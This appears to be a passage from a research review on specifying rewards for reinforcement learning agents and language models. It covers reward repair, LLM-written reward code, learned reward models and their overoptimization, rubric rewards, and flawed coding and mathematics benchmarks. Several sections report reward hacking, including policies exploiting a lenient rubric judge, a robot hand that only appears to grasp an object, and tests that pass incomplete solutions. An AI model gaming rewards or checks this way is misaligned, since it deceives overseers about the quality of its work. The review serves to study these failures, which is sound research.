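Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee for different versions of the method. The stronger kind applies to a version that keeps track of every policy that could still be the best, given the comparisons so far. This version compares the agent with the reference policy unless that would reveal too little, in which case it compares the two remaining policies whose difference is most uncertain.

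The total true return lost over T rounds then grows no faster than roughly √T. Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the limit on the total loss and halves the limit on the average loss per round. The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features. The researchers confirmed the growth rate on three tiny random environments, each with 729 policies, but only when they ruled out policies much more readily than the theorem allows. Keeping track of the remaining policies is impractical in the larger tasks, so the main experiments didn't use this version.

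The version they did use always compares the agent with the reference policy. It guarantees that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof requires error-free comparisons of every possible run, based on how much each run loses relative to the best policy, but the program in the experiments made noisy comparisons of total reward. The guarantee may also be very weak, because a random policy can serve as the reference.

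A choice between four options, A to D, shows what this version can and can't do. The proxy ranks A first and D second, and the reference policy always picks C. A person prefers C to A, so the repair lowers the reward for A, and the agent switches to D. If D is the best option, a single comparison has corrected the reward. With 100 options, comparing random pairs would take about 50 comparisons on average just to include A. But if B is the best option, the agent still chooses D. The person prefers D to C, and the proxy already ranks D above C, so no comparison will reveal that the proxy ranks B too low.

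### How much human work repair would take

The tests with a random starting reward are good evidence that a rough proxy contains useful information. In the tomato grid, the proxy needed very little correction, since its only fault was the reward for the sprinkler. It is harder to tell how much correction the COVID and insulin proxies needed, because g was a neural network with more than a million parameters, which the designer can't read as a list of changes.

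The experiments don't measure how much effort repair would save a person. In each round, the method compares every run by the agent with every run by the reference policy. Both have the same number of runs, so the number of comparisons is the square of that number. In the smallest case, 19 runs each give 361 comparisons. The last column assumes that a person needs one minute per comparison.

| Task | Comparisons per round | Hours of work |
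|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | 361 | 6 |
| Traffic | 361 | 6 |
| Insulin | 1,521 | 25 |
| COVID | 6,241 | 104 |

Repair was ahead in the COVID task after two rounds of comparisons, which would take a person about 208 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. A designer could probably write a much better proxy in that time. The 6,241 pairs in a round contain only 158 different runs, so ranking the runs directly might provide the same information faster. The researchers also chose the batch sizes partly to limit how much retraining they had to do, since an agent is retrained after each round, so smaller batches might require fewer comparisons overall.

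A minute may be too short for some of these judgements. To judge a COVID run, a person would have to weigh infections, economic damage and public anger against one another over 192 days, the same trade-off that makes the weights in a reward function hard to choose. The program could make this trade-off consistently because it had the formula. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the program's judgements on the grid noisier, so that its accuracy on a pair it had judged correctly 90% of the time fell to 75%, the repaired rewards led to worse behaviour.

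One advantage of comparisons over writing a formula is that nobody has to name the missing attribute in advance. A designer who forgot the political cost of lockdowns might still object to strict rules imposed while infections are low. The experiments didn't test whether people would notice this, because the program's formula already included political cost.

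## Reward code written by language models

In most of the cases so far, a person wrote the proxy, but a large language model can now write it instead. These models can program, and they learn from vast amounts of text, including much about what people like and dislike, so they might make a full reward as easy to write as a rough one.

### How Eureka searches for a reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of the same name that automates the trial and error human designers go through. The system gives OpenAI's GPT-4 a short description of a task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot can measure. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as short programs, and Eureka trains an agent on each. Eureka then picks the best of the 16 using a task score, a human-supplied formula for how well an agent does the task. GPT-4 receives that program with a summary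 of the agent's training and writes 16 new versions.

The summary lists the task score and the value of each reward term at several points during training. If a term hardly changes, the agent isn't learning from it, and the instructions suggest rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. Without these details, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

Eureka runs five separate searches of five rounds each and keeps the best reward function. With 16 candidates per round, it can try up to 400 reward functions for one task, whereas participants in the Hungry Thirsty study tried about four.

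Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks, from balancing a pole to throwing an object from one robot hand to another. They compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Agents trained on Eureka's rewards did at least as well on 24 tasks. In the abstract, Ma and colleagues describe this as outperforming the experts on 83% of tasks, but that figure includes ties. The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the task score alone and 1 the result of training on the expert reward. Ma and colleagues capped each task at 3 on this scale so that a few high results, such as 12 for opening a cabinet, would not dominate the average.

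The comparison favours the expert rewards because researchers had tuned the training settings for them, but it also favours Eureka, which selected its rewards using the same score used in the comparison.

In these experiments, the task score serves as the true reward, which an agent may find hard to learn from. Eureka therefore automates the search for a proxy the agent can learn from, but a person still has to state the goal. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a score that people can easily define. Even for their most striking result, a robot hand that spins a pen, people specified the sequence of positions the pen had to pass through.

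### The running robot

In one task, a simulated humanoid robot has to run as fast as possible. The written score is

score = distance covered − distance covered one step earlier

and one reward from the search is

reward = e^(speed/5) + e^(height/10) − e^(effort/5).

Speed is the robot's forward speed, height is the height of its torso, and effort is the overall size of the commands sent to its joints. The reward from the previous round had only the speed and height terms, without the divisions by 5 and 10. The training summary showed that the speed term had risen from 1 to about 200 while the height term had stayed at about 3.3, so GPT-4 rescaled both and added the effort term. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

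The generated reward favours speed far more than posture, although its terms for posture and effort make it look like a fuller statement of the goal. A robot running at 5 metres per second with its torso at 1.2 metres gains 0.60 by speeding up to 6 metres per second, and only 0.01 by raising its torso 10 centimetres. Eureka also selects rewards only by distance. If the height term had led to a more natural but slower run, the search would have discarded that reward.

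Because the score may not match what people want, Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka on this task without it. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round, and a person described the resulting behaviour in plain words. The first robot moved in squat jumps, the second waddled with its torso low, and the third hopped on one foot. GPT-4's next reward left out an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask for it back. Twenty students then compared videos of the final robot, produced after four comments, and the one trained on the best of hundreds of candidate rewards from the scored search. A large majority preferred the final robot, although it ran slightly slower, which suggests that the score was also only a proxy for what people want.

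### Errors in the generated code

Ma and colleagues published many of the generated rewards, and some of the code doesn't do what GPT-4 intended. In one task, a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 added a term to penalise spinning the object too fast:

penalty = e^(−10 × (spin − 5)) if the spin is above 5, and 0 otherwise.

Because of the minus sign, the penalty shrinks as the spin increases. It is 0.37 at a spin of 5.1 but only 0.00005 at a spin of 6. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, so nothing in that score would have led the search to reject the term.

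The humanoid's final reward from the run with human feedback has similar faults. One term is meant to reward alternating leg movements, but it depends on the difference between two joint positions at a single moment, so a robot could earn it by holding a fixed pose. Another is meant to penalise having both feet off the ground, but it uses two joint forces instead of the force sensors, and it pools the result over all the robots training in parallel, so every robot loses the same amount. The students still liked the way the robot ran, which suggests that a reward can work despite such errors and that watching the robot won't reveal them.

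In another task, the problem is a faulty score. The description tells the robot to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the score checks only whether the spout is close to the bucket, so a robot could succeed without tilting the kettle. An expert's reward led to a success rate of 11%, and one revision by GPT-4 raised it to 91%. Both rewards consist entirely of distances between the hands, the kettle and the bucket. GPT-4 added no term for pouring or water, although the description it was given mentioned both.

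### Rewards without a task score

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write reward code from a one-sentence instruction, with no task score to guide a search. An expert first describes the simulator in code, lists some useful functions and may add an example reward from another task. The system runs each generated program and sends any error messages back to GPT-4. This reduced the share of programs with errors from 10% to almost none, although error messages can't reveal a program that runs without errors but rewards the wrong thing.

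Agents trained with reward code written by a language model learned about as well as those trained with expert rewards, or better, on 13 of 17 tasks in which a robot handles objects. The researchers also tried six movements, such as a backflip, for which they had no expert reward. They judged 100 runs of each movement by eye and counted 94% to 100% as successful.

In this method, the person's main job is to watch videos of the trained agent and comment on them. A four-legged robot that was supposed to lie down ended up the wrong way up, and one comment corrected this. Xie and colleagues imagine a user who asks a robot to open a cabinet but doesn't say to pull the handle. Pulling the edge of the door would also open the cabinet but could damage it. The user has left out an attribute, as with the vase, and will find out only if the robot pulls the edge in a video.

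Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used no reward code at all. After each attempt, they gave the older model GPT-3 a written account of the outcome and asked whether it met the user's objective. A yes became a reward of 1 and a no became 0. (Developers now also use language models as graders when training other language models.)

One task was a game in which one player offers to share a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A user may struggle to say that 32.4% is the smallest share they would accept, but can easily say whether they would accept a particular offer. GPT-3 judged other offers accurately when given a single example and a short explanation, but its accuracy fell by about 32% on average without the explanation.

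Across three kinds of games and negotiations, this method trained agents an average of 35% more accurately than the alternatives Kwon and colleagues tested. Ten users rated an agent trained for their objective as a better match than one trained for a different objective. This shows only that the users' descriptions had some effect, not how closely the agent followed them. People had to write code for each task to turn outcomes into text.

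### A test with a newer model

All these results come from models released by early 2023. Models have since become far more capable, and researchers are still developing such methods, in systems such as *ROOT* (2026) and *RDA* (2026). In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 to write complete rewards for the traffic, COVID and insulin tasks. They compared these with the results of a new method, EARS (Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification), which chooses attributes and weights separately.

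In EARS, one copy of Gemini plays a person with a stake in the task, and another plays a facilitator who draws out possible objectives. They discard any objective that the available observations can't measure, and write a short program for each of the others, with an estimated range of values. EARS then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two attributes, using random values from these ranges. For example, one question might be whether a few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown are better than more cases under looser rules. EARS calculates the objectives' weights from the answers, and picks each new question to settle the largest remaining disagreement about the weights. This requires no simulator, because the outcomes are generated without finding a policy that would produce them, and some may be impossible.

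For each task, either a program answered the questions using the true reward, or Gemini answered them from a written description of the goal. The researchers then used the trajectory alignment coefficient to measure how well each finished reward ranked 500 trajectories from the simulator. The table gives the results for the insulin task when Gemini had only a description. A realistic description is one a careful person might write, while a detailed one comes from a language model that has seen the formula for the true reward.

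| Method | True reward puts health first | True reward combines cost and risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini writes the reward, realistic description | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| EARS, realistic description | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Gemini writes the reward, detailed description | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| EARS, detailed description | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Ignoring ties, 0.27 means the reward ranks about 64% of pairs correctly, and 0.85 means more than 92%. Each figure averages only three runs, and the lowest two are very uncertain.

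Extra detail did not help Gemini write the health reward, perhaps because even the detailed description mentioned a penalty for leaving the target glucose range without giving the range or specifying that low readings are worse. Under the true reward, the ideal reading is about 139 milligrams per decilitre. The penalty is about 25 for a reading 69 below that, but only about 8.4 for a reading 69 above it. A language model wrote the description and left this out even though it had the exact formula. EARS did well with the same description, so Gemini may have used medical knowledge to fill the gap when it compared outcomes.

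General knowledge helped less with the COVID reward that includes political cost. EARS scored 0.73 when the program answered 2,000 questions, but 0.32 when Gemini answered from the detailed description. Without political cost, the scores were 0.94 and 0.71. When political cost is included, the agent loses 10 points for raising restrictions by one level when nobody is infected, as many as it loses for 100 days at the strictest level. The realistic description says only that the agent should be very hesitant to do this, which isn't enough to work out the 100-day figure.

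EARS produced better rewards than direct prompting in nearly all the comparisons based on descriptions. The main exception was one of the traffic rewards. EARS also used the language model far more. The scores based on the program's answers may be slightly too high, because the researchers fitted the program to the same 500 trajectories they used for the final test.

A bigger limitation is that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't train any agents on the finished rewards, because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation. The 500 trajectories came from agents learning from the true reward. Those agents gained nothing by blocking an on-ramp or otherwise exploiting a flaw in a proxy, so the coefficient would probably not detect such flaws here.

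### Fuller rewards or longer code

*Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a reasonable case that language models make more complete reward functions easier to write, because the models have common-sense knowledge and can write code. EARS provides some evidence for this. When the researchers replaced Gemini's list of attributes with the simulator's raw measurements, the scores in the insulin task fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. Gemini had evidently found a short list that covered much of what mattered, a task that a human designer may never finish.

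Ma and colleagues found that Eureka improved on expert rewards even when those were poor. They suspect that people know which quantities matter but are bad at turning them into a reward, which suggests leaving that step to the language model. Their explanation fits the Hungry Thirsty results, and it may well be true of robot hands, where the relevant quantities are mostly positions and speeds. It is less convincing for driving, where Knox and colleagues struggled even to define the attributes.

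The opposing view is that a language model reproduces the designer's omissions in longer code. The kettle task shows this clearly, and the running robot shows it to a lesser degree. In both, the reward had several terms, but the score used to evaluate it measured only one thing. Automation can make a bad score more harmful, because a search through 400 rewards is more likely to find one that exploits the score than a designer's four attempts are. Longer code is also harder to check, and a reader could easily miss the minus sign in the penalty for spinning.

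Which view is right probably depends on the attribute. Most people want a cabinet door to stay on its hinges, so a language model will probably include that without being asked. But the number of lockdown days that are as bad as one unnecessary tightening depends on the people who would live under the lockdown. EARS could ask them, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have not yet tested whether people can give meaningful answers about imaginary outcomes.

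## Preferences, rubrics and tests as rewards for language models

People can usually say which of two things in front of them is better, even if they may find it hard to weigh hypothetical lockdowns. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers train language models on rewards learned from such judgements, a method that comes from work on simulated robots. They also use checklists and automatic tests as rewards.

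### Judging a backflip and specifying one

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip, called the pair a tie or skipped it. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could repeatedly flip and land upright. It had practised for about 70 simulated hours, of which the person saw an hour at most.

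The researchers also wrote a reward by hand, which took them two hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the code, which amounts to

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × backslide).

Backroll is how fast the body turns backwards, height is the height of the body, and backslide is how fast it travels backwards. Effort is the command to each joint multiplied by the joint's speed, summed over all joints. This reward also produced a backflip, but OpenAI calls it "a lot less elegant". The formula has no term for landing upright, so the robot lands well only to the extent that a good landing helps it keep turning. A person comparing two clips can reject the one that shows the robot on its back, without having to list landing as a criterion or decide whether height should count for 0.3 or 0.5.

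This evidence comes from a single task, and the researchers gave the feedback and judged the elegance themselves. The time saved was also modest and depends on giving enough comparisons. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019), an agent trained with the same method on 350 labels managed one backflip.

Judging behavior can also be hard. In the video game Qbert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In another task, a robot hand meant to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added thick lines to the picture to help people judge depth. Comparisons reward behavior that looks right to the judge, which is a proxy for what the judge wants.

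### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model is a neural network that learns a reward function from such judgements. Christiano and colleagues used the same preference formula as Preference-Based Reward Repair:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Here r(A) is the total reward the network gives to clip A. If people prefer A to B three times in four, the formula fits when r(A) − r(B) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If they also prefer B to C three times in four, then r(A) − r(C) ≈ 2.2, and the formula predicts that people would prefer A to C nine times in ten, although nobody has compared those two clips.

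Training adjusts the network's rewards to make the recorded answers more likely. If the network gives A 3 points and B 1.5, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is σ(3 − 1.5) ≈ 82%. Choosing A therefore pushes the two rewards slightly further apart, while choosing B pushes them together about 4.5 times as strongly. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer one question in ten at random, which lowers the 82% to 79%.

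Agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In one robot task, agents trained on human comparisons did better than agents trained on comparisons a program made using the true reward, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour clips where the robot stood upright, which was useful reward shaping.

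A reward learned from people's comparisons of an agent's behaviour is reliable only for behaviour like that in the comparisons. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points in the table-tennis game Pong but not to score any, so the rallies could go on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the goal. Collecting comparisons throughout training helps, because people then judge what the agent has recently learned to do.

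With language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. The reward model is usually a language model too, with an added output for the score.

### How far an agent can push a learned reward

Finding out when a learned reward stops being useful requires measuring the true reward repeatedly during training, which is expensive if every measurement needs people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labelled pairs and kept the rest for testing.

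They then optimised answers against each proxy using best-of-n sampling and ordinary reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model wrote n answers and they kept the one with the highest proxy score. For both methods, they measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the original one by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is an upper bound and grows very slowly with n.

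The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The curves below fit the gold score when the original policy's score is set to 0. The constants α and β are positive and depend on the proxy. The other rows follow from the formulas by calculus.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
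| Score at the peak | α² / 4β | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance where the gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

With made-up constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2 with a gold score of 1, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. With 1,000 answers the score is still 0.95. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million answers, so the amount of sampling required limits the damage. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, its gold score peaks at 1.36 at about d = 2.7 and falls back to zero at about d = 7.4.

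Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it with 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes.

For the gold score to fall, the proxy has to be systematically wrong about answers unlike those it learned from. Random errors would not be enough. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then real and half is luck, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of a systematic error. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the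 proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

Larger proxies and more data allowed more optimisation before the gold score peaked, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original policy. This differs from the traffic and COVID simulations, where stronger agents did more harm under the same proxy, but Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes. Penalising the policy for moving away from the original had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they suspected that other training settings might give a different result.

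The gold model's judgements also differ from what people want, and this experiment can't measure that difference. If the gold and proxy models make the same mistake, the experiment counts it as correct.

### What later work confirms and revises

These results came from older language models, in the GPT-3 family, but the general pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Performance, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization and may have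 made it worse.

The 2022 experiments left open how the amount of data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer this with a simple model. Suppose the true scores of all possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which only a share p are suitable for a given prompt. Even someone who used the data perfectly could therefore do no better than choose the best of about 2pM answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If K is the KL divergence the policy may use, the average gain is at most

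s × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

With s = 1 and p = 1%, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3, and a million allow 4.5, so a hundred times as much human work raises the maximum gain by 37%. The formula also gives a limit on how far to optimise. With 10,000 comparisons, allowing a divergence above 5.3 cannot raise the maximum gain and gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. With a million comparisons, the threshold is 9.9.

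They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on the amount of data explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. This close fit is a little surprising because the theory, like the first information bound in the theory section, assumes that the score of one answer gives no information about any other, whereas real reward models generalise across answers. The formula describes the best possible use of the data, so it does not predict how much true reward a policy loses by over-optimising the proxy.

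Both follow-ups, like the original experiment, use a model's judgement as the ground truth. They give good evidence that an agent can over-optimise a learned reward, but it is less certain where the peak lies for real human preferences.

### Rubrics

Comparisons don't tell the agent why one answer is better. A rubric does, because it is a list of criteria, each with a weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt. A language model wrote the items after seeing a reference answer, and another model, the judge, checked which ones each new answer met. In one version of the method, the reward is

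reward = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items.

Essential items have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a likely mistake has a weight of 0.9.

A rubric might grade answers to a parent whose baby has a fever. The essential items could be advising the parent to see a doctor urgently and giving the temperature at which a fever is dangerous. Offering fluids could be important, a reassuring tone could be optional, and recommending aspirin could be a mistake to avoid. The weights add up to 3.9. An answer that meets every item except the advice to see a doctor scores 2.9/3.9 ≈ 0.74. An answer that includes that advice but leaves out the fluids and the reassurance gets the same score. The sum treats the two answers as equally good, even though the labels look sensible.

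Gunjal and colleagues had more success when they left the weighing to the judge, which read the rubric and gave each answer a single mark from 1 to 10. They compared training methods on 1,000 health questions, scored against rubrics written by doctors:

| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
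| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A language model can do much of the work of writing rubrics, but it does better with a reference answer, which supplies some of the knowledge an expert would bring. A short generic rubric used for every prompt, with items such as being concise and containing correct information, is quicker to write than a rubric for each prompt, but it did worse in a separate comparison. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the requirements and common mistakes that a generic rubric misses.

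GPT-4o mini judged answers both during training and in the final health evaluation, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. A test with multiple-choice science questions avoids most of this problem, and there the best rubric method's gain over marking without a rubric was smaller, at 7%.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways rubric-based training can go wrong. The judge may give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters. To detect the first problem, the researchers had three stronger models from different developers apply the same rubric. In training with a weak judge, the score rose a lot, but much of the gain disappeared when the stronger models graded the answers. The weak judge gave too much credit, for instance, when an answer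 met only part of a multi-part criterion, and the policy exploited this more as training went on.

A better judge reduced this problem but could not make up for an incomplete rubric. When the rubric left out important ways for an answer to fail, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Training had improved the answers by the listed criteria but apparently made them worse overall. The rubric's omissions resemble the missing attributes in the COVID and driving rewards, though the judges were again language models, not people who needed the answers.

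Researchers have started to study the two faults separately. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the judge known biases and observes how the policy exploits them during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring answers on a random part of the rubric each time. This may make it harder for the policy to tailor answers to particular items, but it can't reward a quality that no item mentions.

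### Unit tests and answer matching

Some tasks seem to need no such judgement. A program can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution and give a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is a rubric with a single item. For code, developers use unit tests, which are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results.

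*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) counts both answer matching and unit tests as proxies. Answer matching usually ignores the reasoning, so a wrong argument that ends in the right number earns full reward. It may also give no reward to a correct answer in an unexpected format. Unit tests cover only the chosen inputs, so a sorting function may pass tests on three lists and still fail on an empty one.

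Building a good test also means deciding what not to check. SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, takes its tests from real software projects. Each problem starts from a reported fault that the developers later fixed. The language model gets the report and the code from before the fix. Its solution must pass tests that failed before the fix and passed after it, as well as older tests that confirm nothing else has broken. But the developers wrote the new tests to check their own fix, not every possible solution.

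### Audits of exact checks

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers later reviewed each of 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

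In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a particular function name that wasn't in the description, so working solutions that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't include. One set covered three separate faults, although the description included only one.

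OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models often failed them, so they are more likely than the rest to have bad tests. The 59.4% figure therefore applies only to those problems. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the full set of 500 is flawed, even though three experts had already checked each problem.

OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher examined the flagged tasks more closely and judged 200 broken (27% of the public tasks). Engineers reviewed them separately and judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, because neither group reviewed the tasks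 that the filter had passed.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person's audit of the full set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate also counts tasks whose tests check too little, so that an incomplete solution can pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

Mathematics tests have had errors too. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems in FrontierMath, and a program can verify the answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

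These are evaluation sets, so the audits do not measure how often the checks used as training rewards are wrong. Training sets are usually much larger, so experts probably spend less time on each item. But some flaws matter less in training. Many methods compare several answers to the same prompt (Gunjal and colleagues used 16). If an overly strict test rejects all of them, they all score the same and the model learns little or nothing from that task. A test that checks too little is more dangerous, because it rewards incomplete solutions. Measuring the effect would require auditing training tasks and comparing models trained before and after the repairs.

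The audits do support the narrower claim that specialists often failed to write exact checks, even after several rounds of review and for tasks where success seems well defined. Their checks fell short of OpenAI's standard for perfect tests, which should fully verify that the code works, ignore unimportant details of how it works, and resist shortcuts. These requirements can conflict, because relaxing a test to accept more correct solutions can also let in more wrong ones.

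### Errors that help

A wrong reward doesn't always hold a model back. Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises during training:

- **Harmful errors** give a bad answer a high reward, so that the model learns to produce it, or a middling reward that slows down learning.
- **Benign errors** make little difference, either because the mistaken reward is still below the model's current average or because the model almost never gives that answer.
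- **Beneficial errors** give a low reward to a mediocre answer that the model would otherwise settle for.

The last kind exists because of how common training methods work. In the simplest version of the theory, the push towards an answer is

push = probability of the answer × (its reward − the current average reward).

Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8, and all others −1. The model initially gives the best answer 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time, so its average reward is about −0.82. The push towards the best answer is 0.001 × 1.82 ≈ 0.0018, and towards the mediocre one 0.1 × 1.62 ≈ 0.16, which is almost 90 times as strong. The model soon gives the mediocre answer nearly every time. Its average reward is then close to 0.8, so the best answer is only 0.2 better than average and too rare for that to have much effect.

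If the mediocre answer instead gets a reward of −1, the average falls to −0.998. Only the best answer now has a reward above the average, so the model moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof covers a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and exactly calculated updates. It also assumes that learning one answer has no direct effect on the others. If the best and mediocre answers have much in common, learning one may help with the other, and the delay can disappear.

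Their experiments with real language models test related predictions. In one, Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, had to follow two formatting instructions at once. The true reward was 1 for following both and 0 otherwise, while a proxy gave 0.5 for each instruction followed. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, the model trained on partial credit sometimes learned only the easy one, while the model trained on the true reward learned both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. In other cases, partial credit taught both instructions quickly and the true reward failed, as expected when complete successes are too rare to learn from.

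In this experiment, the proxy did harm by rewarding mediocre answers, which is the reverse of the beneficial error. The direct evidence for beneficial errors comes from the proof and from small simulations with the same simple policies.

In the other experiment, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and treated a separate reward model as the true reward. Designers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it ranks the better answer first. Shang and colleagues also tried a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes likely to be benign. This version usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A designer who picks the most accurate reward model may therefore not get the best language model.

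In the example with three rewards, the best answer still ranks highest after the mediocre answer is marked down, so the proxy is still well specified. A designer needs to know the true reward to make such an error on purpose, as with the simulated bird's novelty bonus. Here the designer also needs to know how often the model gives each mediocre answer.
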